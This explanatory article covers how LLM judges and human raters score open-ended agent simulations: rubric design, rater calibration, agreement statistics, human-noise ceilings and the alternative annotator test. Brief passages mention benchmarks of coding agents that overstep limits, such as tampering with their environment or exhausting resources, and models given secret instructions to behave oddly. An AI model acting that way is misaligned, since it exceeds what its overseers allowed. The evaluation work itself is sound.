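# When LLM judges and human raters agree on rubric scores for open-ended agent simulations

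## How a simulated interaction is scored against a rubric

An open-ended agent simulation tests an AI system by having it act out an unscripted situation, such as a negotiation, a counselling conversation or a workplace task. The test produces a transcript of everything the participants said and did, including any use of software tools. A grader then scores the transcript against a rubric, which is a set of criteria fixed in advance, with a description of what earns each score. The grader may be a human rater or a large language model (LLM) instructed to apply the rubric, known as an LLM judge.

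Even with a clear rubric, whether an LLM judge and a careful person give nearly the same scores depends on details such as what the rubric leaves open and how several people's scores become one reference score. A single agreement figure doesn't show these details.

### Who takes part, and why there is no answer key

A simulation needs a target agent, which is the AI system whose behaviour the grader scores, and someone to play the other party. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) pairs two characters, each played by an LLM or a person, and gives each a goal that the other cannot see. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to sell it for $90. They take turns until one leaves or they reach 20 turns.

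Newer tests often use a model to play the user. For *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) rejected scripted users because a script cannot react to what the chatbot has just written. They also rejected human role-players because having people pretend to be in crisis raises ethical questions and adds cost. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool for measuring how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, one model plays the user and also makes up the replies of any software the target agent tries to use.

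A negotiation can't be scored with an answer key, as a multiple-choice test can, because the right move depends on earlier moves. Zhou and colleagues point out that a seller might hold out for more after a generous offer, but defend the price or threaten to walk away after a low one, and any of these responses could be good play.

Programs can still check some things. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, a program can check whether the database holds a reservation. But fixed checks can also give the wrong result. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that led to what Anthropic considered a better solution for the customer. Programs also can't check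 whether an agent was tactful by looking in a database. Some designers therefore use both programs and LLM judges. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, combines exact-match tests with an LLM judge that scores the quality of the conversation.

Educational testing has the same difficulty with essays and spoken answers. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a manual from the US testing organisation ETS, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) start from the point that graders usually cannot mark such responses right or wrong and have to rate the level of skill each one shows.

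### The parts of a rubric

AI researchers borrowed the word "rubric" from education, along with much of the procedure. Each criterion in a rubric is one thing the grader has to score. *SOTOPIA* has seven, including how far the character achieved its goal, whether it kept its secrets and how the encounter affected the relationship. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of reasoning, each criterion is meant to be clear, atomic (one aspect only), measurable and independent of the rest. Independence is hard to maintain in simulations because one line of the transcript can affect two scores. For example, a buyer who insults the seller may lose both the deal and the friendship.

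Each criterion then needs score levels. Zhou and colleagues scored goal completion from 0 to 10, relationships from −5 to 5 because a relationship can get worse, and secret-keeping from −10 to 0 because keeping a secret is the minimum expected. Testing can help determine the number of levels. For *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, researchers tried scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judge models. They chose five points for the severity of safety failures, since the judges agreed most on that scale, and used three levels (failure, partial success, success) for a coarser criterion. That trial compared models with one another, so it doesn't show how many levels people can use consistently.

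Anchor examples are samples of behaviour, each assigned to a score level, that show how the rubric's descriptions apply to real cases. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend a set that covers all the levels, shows different styles of response at the same level and includes unusual cases. They also recommend that several experts agree on the score for each sample.

Some rubrics also have a gating rule, under which one answer decides whether later criteria apply. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a version of the VERA-MH rubric with five criteria, the first of which is whether the chatbot detected signs of suicide risk. If the grader marks that criterion "Not Relevant" because the user gave no such signs, the other four automatically become "Not Relevant" too. Two graders who disagree about whether the first criterion is relevant can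 therefore disagree on all five, so the researchers also calculated agreement with the affected ratings removed.

The last part is the rule that combines scores. Within each criterion, Bentley and colleagues let the worst behaviour decide: one seriously harmful reply earns "High Potential for Harm" however good the rest was. Averages are more forgiving. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, the judge passes or fails each criterion $r$ of a task $q$, and the task score is a weighted average,

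$$s_q = \frac{\sum_r w_{q,r}\, y_{q,r}}{\sum_r w_{q,r}},$$

where $y_{q,r}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $w_{q,r}$ is the importance a human annotator gave the criterion. The benchmark score is the plain average over tasks. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese-language chats, instead pools all the verdicts and reports the share that came back "yes".

The two rules can give quite different scores for the same verdicts. Suppose the agent meets both criteria in one task and two of eight in another, and all criteria have equal weight. Averaging by task gives (1.00 + 0.25) / 2, or about 63 per cent, while pooling gives 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent.

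### One overall score or many small ones

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, use the standard distinction between holistic and analytic rubrics. A grader using a holistic rubric weighs all the criteria together and gives one overall score, while a grader using an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately. Scoring can be holistic even when the instructions list criteria. For example, the judge prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026) lists criteria without weights, then requires one rating from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). This leaves the weighting to the judge, and no one can recover it from the rating.

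A rubric can use yes/no questions or graded scales. A scale records degree, but graders who agree on the facts can still score differently because some give top marks more freely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), when only a 5 out of 5 counted as a pass, three Claude models passed 12.5, 56.2 and 79.2 per cent of the same correct reports.

A rubric can produce graded ratings from yes/no questions. In the current version of VERA-MH, as Belli and colleagues describe it, the judge answers up to 35 questions, nearly all yes/no, and each answer determines the next question. Within a criterion, the questions are ordered from the most to the least severe failing. A "yes" fixes the rating and moves the judge on to the next criterion, and the chatbot gets "Best Practice" only if every answer is "no". The designers can then see the first failing that kept the chatbot from the top rating, but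 not any others, because the judge skips the criterion's remaining questions.

### How people score a transcript

Human scoring starts with choosing the raters. Zhou and colleagues recruited theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates scored a sample episode and explained their scores in writing. The researchers read the explanations, compared the scores with their own, and accepted 43 of 235 candidates. For suicide risk, Bentley and colleagues used six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience.

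Raters then train by studying the rubric and the anchor examples and scoring practice responses whose agreed scores they have not seen. McCaffrey and colleagues would make this practice scoring a formal qualifying test, often called a calibration test, which raters retake at intervals. Those who fail get more training or drop out of the session. The training is meant to get raters to interpret the rubric the same way before any score counts. Raters also learn parts of the standard that are not in the written rubric, through the examples and the corrections they receive during practice. A judge given only the rubric lacks this information.

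Raters score each interaction independently, since conferring can lead them to agree for reasons unrelated to the rubric. Where possible, they also score blind. Bentley and colleagues had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rate each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it.

How raters interpret and use the scoring criteria also changes over time, which *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) calls rater drift. Testing programmes check for drift by mixing in responses that already have an agreed score. McCaffrey and colleagues describe one programme that did this at every tenth response and another that did it at roughly every twentieth. Senior staff may also rescore a sample of a rater's work. The clinicians' study used a lighter check, in which the researchers calculated agreement after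 every 30 conversations and gave general feedback.

Finally, researchers combine the human ratings into a consensus score, which they use as the reference for evaluating the LLM judge. Zhou and colleagues took the mean. Bentley and colleagues took the rating that at least two of three clinicians had chosen. Of their 450 sets of ratings (90 conversations, five criteria), 336 were unanimous and 113 split two to one. In the single three-way split, they used the psychologist's rating. Both methods lose information about disagreement. A majority rating doesn't show whether the clinicians were unanimous or split two to one, and averaging +2 and −2 gives 0, a score neither rater chose.

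### How an LLM judge scores a transcript

An LLM judge's prompt has to contain nearly everything a human rater would learn in training. It normally includes the transcript, the rubric, any background the judge needs and the required answer format. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions as their human raters, and Bentley and colleagues reused the item wording from the clinicians' form. In *T1-Bench*, the judge also receives the inputs and outputs of every tool call.

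The LLM judge and the human raters need the same material as well as the same instructions. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, human experts listened to the audio while the judge read each system's text output. The speech occasionally departed from the text, so they were sometimes rating different content. Judges can also be given something like blinding. When Gupta and colleagues tested models with secret instructions to behave oddly, they removed those instructions from what the judge saw.

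Many prompts, including *SOTOPIA*'s, require a written rationale before the score. To score relationships in *SOTOPIA*, the judge must describe the relationship before the interaction, how it changed, and what happened to the character's reputation. The prompt in *Judging the Judges* forbids any rationale. A rationale gives a human checker something to read, but it may not describe what produced the score. Belli and colleagues consider the accuracy of such explanations debatable and prefer the record of yes/no answers.

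The judge usually returns its score in a fixed, machine-readable format so that a program can collect thousands of scores. One common refinement, which Anthropic recommends, is to let the judge answer "Unknown" when the transcript does not contain enough information, because it may otherwise fabricate a basis for its score. Another is to use the probability the language model computes for each possible score, rather than recording only the top choice. Huynh and colleagues weight each score by its probability, so a judge that puts 60 per cent on a 4 and 40 per cent on a 3 gives a 3.6.

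Designers also have to decide whether the judge scores all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Anthropic advises separate calls. The judge in *Prosa* scores all of a question's criteria together, which avoids paying to process the conversation again for each one.

Because the same model can give different scores to the same transcript, careful teams run it more than once. Gupta and colleagues scored 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal. Repeated scoring measures a judge's consistency but not its accuracy. Some teams also use a panel of different models to limit the effect of any one model's quirks. *GIM* uses a panel of five.

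When results are reported using a threshold, a disagreement about a score affects them only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of it. *Bloom*'s judge, for example, scores behaviour from 1 to 10, and the headline figure is the share of transcripts at 7 or above, so a disagreement between 6 and 7 changes that figure but one between 8 and 10 does not.

### An invented negotiation

In this invented example, the target agent plays a buyer who wants a neighbour's used cargo bike and has a private instruction to pay no more than $600. Another model plays the neighbour, who opens by asking for $750 and mentions the new brakes. The buyer offers $500 and says the paint is in poor shape. The neighbour comes down to $700 and says he has looked after the bike for years. In the fourth turn, the buyer replies that $600 is the most she can pay and that nobody else will want a cargo bike before spring.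 "Fine, take it," says the neighbour. The buyer thanks him and offers to lend him the bike whenever he needs it.

One criterion is "states the price limit to the other party", scored yes or no. It is observable, meaning a grader can settle it by pointing to a line. Here the line is in turn four, so any two careful graders should score it yes.

Small changes in the buyer's wording would make even this criterion harder to score. If she had said she was "hoping to stay around $600", one grader might read that as a limit and another as a wish. If she had called $650 her maximum, the answer would depend on whether the criterion means her true limit or any limit she states, and a grader who had not seen her private instruction could not tell whether $650 was the true one. The rubric must also specify whether a "yes" is good, because revealing your limit is often a mistake in bargaining.

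The other criterion, "preserves the relationship", is scored from −5 to 5. It is interpretive, because the grader has to infer something the transcript never states. One grader gives +2, noting that the two reached a deal and that the buyer thanked the neighbour and offered to lend the bike at the end. Another gives −1, noting the remark about the paint, the pressure in turn four and the neighbour's curt "Fine, take it". Neither has misread the transcript, but they disagree on whether the neighbour is annoyed or just done haggling, and on whether the offer to lend the bike makes up for criticising it.

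Anchor examples help up to a point. The training material for *SOTOPIA* gives an example of a bad annotation, in which a rater gave a relationship score of 5 because the characters "reached a mutual agreement". According to the material, a 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends, and agreement alone earns 0 or 1. An anchor like that would rule out a 5 for the bike sale and might lower the +2 to +1, but the graders would still have to decide how to interpret "Fine, take it".

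The alternative is to rewrite the criterion in observable terms. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from NCIEA, a US centre for educational assessment, describes a reading-test rubric in which "a thorough and accurate explanation" was replaced with "the required concept" plus "two supporting details", and raters agreed more. For the bike sale, the criterion could ask whether the buyer disparaged the item or the seller. The graders would probably agree that the answer is yes. But a buyer who was cold but polite throughout would now pass, even though the neighbour might never speak to her again. NCIEA likewise says the revised rubric must still reflect the purpose of the task.

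How much the disagreement affects the final result depends on how the criterion scores are combined. Averaging over seven criteria shrinks a three-point gap on one of them to less than half a point, but if the lowest score decides the result, the same gap can be the difference between a pass and a fail.

### Why use a judge, and why check it

LLM judges are used mainly because they take less time and money than human raters. The benchmark results that Gupta and colleagues published with *Bloom* cover four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination, or 19,200 transcripts in total. *SOTOPIA*'s raters took 10 to 15 minutes per episode. At ten minutes each, reading every *Bloom* transcript once would take 3,200 hours, and a consensus needs two or three readings. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one chatbot on 200 simulated conversations at around $220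 as of May 2026, including both simulation and judging. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a comparison of grading methods by the US research organisation RAND, reports that an LLM with a single rubric in several cases matched or beat non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the time and money. Speed also matters because developers want results before they release a model.

None of this shows that the scores are right, and an inaccurate judge makes its errors at the same speed and on every transcript. Anthropic therefore advises calibrating judges closely against human experts before reducing human review to occasional checks.

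Agreement between LLM judges and human raters varies a lot with the criterion. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an LLM judge scored the same submissions with the same rubrics. On an image task with a clear target to match, the correlation between the judge's score and the average human score was 0.58 (1 would mean the same ranking, 0 no relation). When the criterion was how funny the rater personally found an acronym, the correlation was 0.16, though people often disagree with each other about humor too.

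Agreement also varies by criterion in dialogue. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had scores that correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 for whether a reply contained the right information, but at only about 0.35 for intention and for style, even after extensive work on the prompt. The researchers had planned to use the judge's scores to train another model. They kept the information criterion and one for similarity of meaning, and dropped intention and style.

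## What agreement statistics show and where human disagreement sets the limit

A correlation of 0.5 between an LLM judge and human raters is hard to interpret on its own. Correlation misses some kinds of disagreement, and 0.5 may be a poor result or close to the best possible one, depending on how well the raters agree with each other.

### What each statistic measures

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts to which two graders gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two graders who each pass 90 per cent of transcripts at random will agree on about 82 per cent of them.

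Cohen's kappa measures how much better than luck two graders did:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same mix of scores but handed them out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and worse than chance gives a negative number. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, so researchers using a scale often prefer weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones.

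Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same transcript, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) chose alpha in *AltRA-Test* because it works with more than two graders, with missing scores, and with categories or ordered scales. Alpha suits studies in which different people rated different transcripts.

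The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between transcripts rather than from the graders. It has several versions, which can differ a lot. An absolute-agreement ICC is lower if one grader always scores two points higher than the others, while a consistency ICC ignores that difference. Some versions measure the reliability of a single grader's scores, and others that of the group's average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996. The typical correlation between two raters was 0.967, which is still very high.

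Correlations measure whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's is the share of transcript pairs that the graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's figure often looks worse than Spearman's for the same scores. For example, if a judge ranks four transcripts as a person does except for swapping the middle two, Spearman's correlation is 0.80 and Kendall's is 0.67.

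### When the behaviour is rare

Safety rubrics often look for rare behaviour, and a person and a judge can then agree on most transcripts even though they mostly flag different ones. Suppose each reads 100 transcripts and flags 5 for threats, but only 2 of the flags fall on the same transcripts. They agree on 94 transcripts, the 2 that both flagged and the 92 that neither did. If the behaviour were common and each flagged 50, agreeing on 94 transcripts would mean that 47 of their flags matched.

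| | 5 flags each | 50 flags each |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2 | 47 |
| Only one flags | 6 | 6 |
| Neither flags | 92 | 47 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Share of one grader's flags that the other shares | 40% | 94% |

When almost every transcript is clean, two graders who each flag a few at random will agree on about 90 per cent of them, so 94 per cent agreement is only about four points better than chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can even be negative. If each grader flags two of 100 transcripts and the flags don't overlap, agreement is 96 per cent but kappa is −0.02.

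Kappa can be near zero despite high raw agreement when nearly all cases get the same rating. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. Kappa between Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 for tampering with the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations and notes that raw agreement was high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, describes the same problem with quality ratings that nearly all had the same value. Its linearly weighted kappa was 0.91 for a count whose values were well spread.

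Some researchers respond by changing the statistic. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For a yes/no criterion, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50 per cent whatever the graders' mix of scores, and it comes to 0.88 in both columns above. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks when one category dominates. The choice of statistic matters less when the verdicts are more balanced. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge passed about 60 per cent of the rubric items, and its agreement with people was 0.63 by kappa and 0.67 by AC1.

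For a safety test, though, an AC1 of 0.93 would be misleading. In the rare case above, the judge missed three of the five transcripts that the person flagged, which were the ones the test was meant to find. A low kappa is appropriate there, but its main weakness is that it depends on very few transcripts, so one more shared flag would raise it from 0.37 to 0.58. The best remedy is to include more transcripts in which the behaviour occurs. The four counts behind the statistic are also more useful than any single figure.

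### Ranking is not level

Suppose a person scores four transcripts 2, 3, 4 and 5 for how manipulative the agent was, and the judge scores them 5, 6, 7 and 8. Every correlation coefficient is 1. But if the team reports the share of transcripts scoring 7 or above, that share is 50% using the judge's scores and 0% using the person's. The absolute-agreement ICC reflects the difference in scores and is only 0.27, while the consistency ICC is 1.

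In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations*, Selak, Krechel and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers questions about simulated production lines, and had two experts and several LLM judges rate 30 of its answers for correctness. Scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 correlated almost equally well with the experts' average, at 0.79 and 0.80. The experts and GPT-5-mini both gave a mean rating of 77 out of 100, but GPT-5.4's mean was 67. Either model could pick out the better of two agents, but switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.4 would lower an agent's reported accuracy by ten points.

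Human raters and LLM judges often agree more on rankings than on the scores themselves. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges tended to give high scores on the same measures as human raters, even where the actual values differed. The paper recommends calibrating the judge's scores to a human baseline. Calibration works if the judge is consistently too harsh or too generous, but it can't fix a wrong ranking.

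Correlations also depend on which transcripts the researchers chose and how much they averaged the scores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of LLM judges rated 300 samples of model behaviour. For guardedness, the correlation between human and LLM scores was 0.60 on individual samples and 0.78 after the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models. They also chose samples that covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The 0.78 is relevant to ranking models, but it is weak evidence that the judges scored any particular transcript correctly.

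### How human noise limits a judge

An LLM judge can't agree perfectly with every human rater if the raters disagree with each other. The usual way to calculate the limit is to treat each rater's score as a true score plus random error, with errors that are independent and equally large for every rater. Under these assumptions, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.49, the true score accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in either rater's scores. Even a judge that gave every transcript its true score would therefore correlate with either rater at only $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$.

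Averaging several raters cancels part of the error. If single raters correlate at $r$, the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

For three raters and $r = 0.49$, the reliability of their mean score is 0.74. A perfect judge would therefore correlate with that mean at about 0.86, the square root of 0.74.

Averaging scores from enough raters almost removes the limit set by human disagreement. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency ratings of 140 speech samples by 80 people. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.37, but that of the 80-person average was 0.979, so a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with the average. A single rater correlated with the average at 0.62. An automated scorer at 0.65 would be slightly better than a typical rater but far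 below the 0.99 maximum.

Disagreement among human raters doesn't explain every case where an LLM judge matches them poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine raters' scores correlate at 0.967, so any large gap between the judge and the raters must have another cause.

In this arithmetic, the "true score" is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. If they all reward politeness on a rubric item meant to measure honesty, the mistake becomes part of the true score, and adding more raters of the same kind won't remove it.

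### Where physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines where disagreement among physicians comes from. HealthBench is a test of how well models answer health questions. Its data include 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, each on whether one response met one of 34 criteria. In nearly all of the 29,511 cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

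The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Since they marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, they would have agreed fairly often by chance. Their agreement after correcting for chance is a little under 0.4.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied accounted for 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent was specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgements, which seems too strong because their model has no term for the response itself. The remainder must therefore also include real differences between good and bad responses.

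A second analysis is more relevant to rubrics because it looks only at whether the physicians disagreed. The criterion explained between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Criteria worded as value judgements produced more disagreement, but the wording features that the study measured explained only 1.2 per cent of the variation. The analysis didn't test the effect of rewriting rubrics, and with 34 criteria it had limited power to detect differences between criteria. Still, it suggests that physicians can agree on how a criterion applies to one response and disagree on how it applies to the next.

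Physicians disagreed more often when a question was ambiguous or left out necessary context (28.0 per cent of cases) than when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4 per cent) or there was no uncertainty (13.2 per cent). These rates cover only the questions that a separate group process had labelled by type of uncertainty. A physician can apparently recognise a good answer to a question that medicine hasn't settled, but has to guess when the patient's age or symptoms are missing, and two physicians may guess differently. Even so, the labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but none of them graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much.

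As the study argues, this much disagreement caps the score any automated grader can reach, but the cap is higher than the 77.5 per cent rate at which physicians agree with each other. When two physicians split, any verdict matches one of them, so a judge that matched every unanimous pair would agree with individual physicians about 89 per cent of the time (77.5 plus half of 22.5).

### Why a judge can seem to beat people

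The correlation between a judge's scores and the average of several people's scores isn't comparable to the correlation between individual people's scores, because the average contains less noise than any one person's scores. Many validation studies nevertheless compare the two and conclude that the judge is as good as a person or better.

In the example with raters who correlate with each other at 0.49, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate with the mean of the first three at $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.74}$, or 0.60. A judge as good as that fourth rater would also get 0.60, and comparing this with 0.49 would wrongly suggest that the judge had beaten human agreement.

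Selak and colleagues point this out about their own results. They had planned to treat the correlation between their two experts, 0.81, as the realistic maximum for a judge. But GPT-4.1's correlation with the experts' average was 0.90, which they call a statistical artefact. By the formula above, a third expert would have reached about 0.85. With only 30 answers, the gap between 0.85 and 0.90 could easily be due to chance.

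The correction can also reverse a conclusion. Across its three tasks, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports an overall correlation of 0.298 between pairs of people and 0.301 between the judge and the mean of three people. It concludes that the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, and it calls human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from the study and the other two from the formula.

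| Task | Two people | Judge and mean of three people | Expected for a fourth person and that mean | Expected for a perfect judge and that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Job-application messages | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The judge probably did at least as well as another person would have on images, but less than half as well on the other two tasks. These estimates are rough because each task had only 54 submissions and the formula is approximate for rank correlations. Still, they don't support the claim that subjectivity alone explains the judge's low agreement with human raters.

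An LLM judge sometimes agrees with the mean human score more closely than another human rater would be expected to. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), pairs of experts correlated at 0.158 on average, while the judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts. A seventeenth expert would be expected to correlate with that mean at about 0.34, so averaging explains only part of the gap. However, nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, which left few differences to rank.

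A fairer comparison gives the human and the judge similar targets. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares each of three raters with the median of the other two, and the judge with the median of all three. This still favours the judge slightly, because its target combines three ratings instead of two. The paper also treats the judge as a fourth rater and measures agreement between each pair of raters, which avoids this problem.

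In *MSI-Bench*, the kappa for individual verdicts was 0.63 between the judge and human annotators and 0.56 between the annotators themselves. But the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before they gave their own verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The judge's slightly higher kappa is therefore weak evidence that it works as well as another person.

### The alternative annotator test

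Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out idea into a formal procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace human raters. It works as follows:

1. Have at least three people and the judge score the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how close the judge is to the remaining people, and how close the left-out person is. With categories, the measure is the share of the others who chose the same one. With a numerical scale, it is the typical distance from their scores.
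3. Give the judge a win if it is at least as close as the left-out person, and give the person a win if they are at least as close as the judge. A tie counts as a win for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work, written $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The share of people that the judge beats is its winning rate, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

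Three people might score a relationship +2, +1 and −1, while the judge scores it +1. The test compares the judge with each person by how close each comes to the other two people's scores. The judge comes closer than the people who gave +2 and −1, and ties with the person who gave +1. The test therefore rewards a judge for staying near the middle of the group, and Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under these rules always gives the majority label or the mean score.

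The size of the allowance strongly affects whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If an expert wins on 80 per cent of items, the judge therefore needs to win on significantly more than 60 per cent. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost more and replacing them saves more money, but this also gives the judge the most leeway against the people whose judgement is hardest to replace. When the researchers varied the allowance for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05.

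Results also vary by criterion. One of their ten datasets contains expert ratings of the emotional support that LLMs gave to queer young people. GPT-4o passed on the dataset as a whole, beating three of the four experts. When the researchers tested the ten criteria separately, every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two models passed on each of five other criteria, and none passed on the remaining four.

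A judge can pass the test without being able to tell good from bad. In one dataset of summaries, the majority of human raters gave 5 out of 5 for consistency on 89 per cent of items. A judge that answered 5 every time would pass, because it would nearly always tie with the human raters. The small model Mistral-7B came close to doing this and passed on consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with uncommon scores, which would matter for any rubric about rare behaviour. They also warn that a judge can pass because the human raters were poor, so researchers should always report how well the raters agreed with each other.

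The original test needs the same people to rate every item. Omar and colleagues, who include the three people who designed the original test, created a version that doesn't. They repeatedly draw three human scores per item, replace one with the judge's, and check whether Krippendorff's alpha for the group falls. The judge passes if disagreement, measured as $1 - \alpha$, grows by no more than 10%. If people alone have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group needs at least about 0.56, with a margin for sampling error.

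Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. High human agreement did not guarantee that a judge would pass. On the Loneliness dataset, human raters had an alpha of 0.90, and substituting the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

The test is too easy to pass when human agreement is very low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass overall while disagreeing with a minority of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

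### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and validity is whether they measure what they are supposed to. Every statistic in this section and the alternative annotator test concern reliability. If the judge and the people make the same mistake, such as taking a long reply for a caring one, their agreement goes up.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared LLM judges with three experts and five crowd workers who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowd workers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The crowd workers' combined scores were reliable, so they weren't scoring at random, yet the experts' scores predicted them no better than the judge's did. The two groups seem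 to have been rating different things, and correcting for noise in the human ratings can't show which group, if either, was rating what the criterion was meant to measure.

Finding this out requires evidence other than the ratings. Omar and colleagues had such evidence for one dataset of images with known labels, which people labelled correctly 94 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the researchers' test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. In simulations, a program that checks the outcome can sometimes provide such evidence. For a criterion such as empathy, researchers usually have to justify their choice of raters instead.

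## Comparisons on social role-play

In social role-play, an LLM judge can usually be checked only against human ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings in 2023, and GPT-4 agreed well with people on some criteria and hardly at all on others. Later comparisons followed their approach, and later benchmarks still borrow their criteria.

### GPT-4 and the crowd workers

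The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters, checked them by hand and combined them into 450 two-player tasks. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70b-chat and MPT-30b-chat played the characters, and people played some of them too. Two crowd workers then scored each episode in a sample of about 200 (222 according to the appendix). Of the 222, 180 were between models and 42 had at least one human player. GPT-4 scored the same episodes.

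In the table below, agreement between workers is measured with kappa, and the last two columns are Pearson correlations between GPT-4's score and the mean human score.

| Criterion | Range | Between workers | GPT-4 and workers, model-played roles | GPT-4 and workers, human-played roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
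| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
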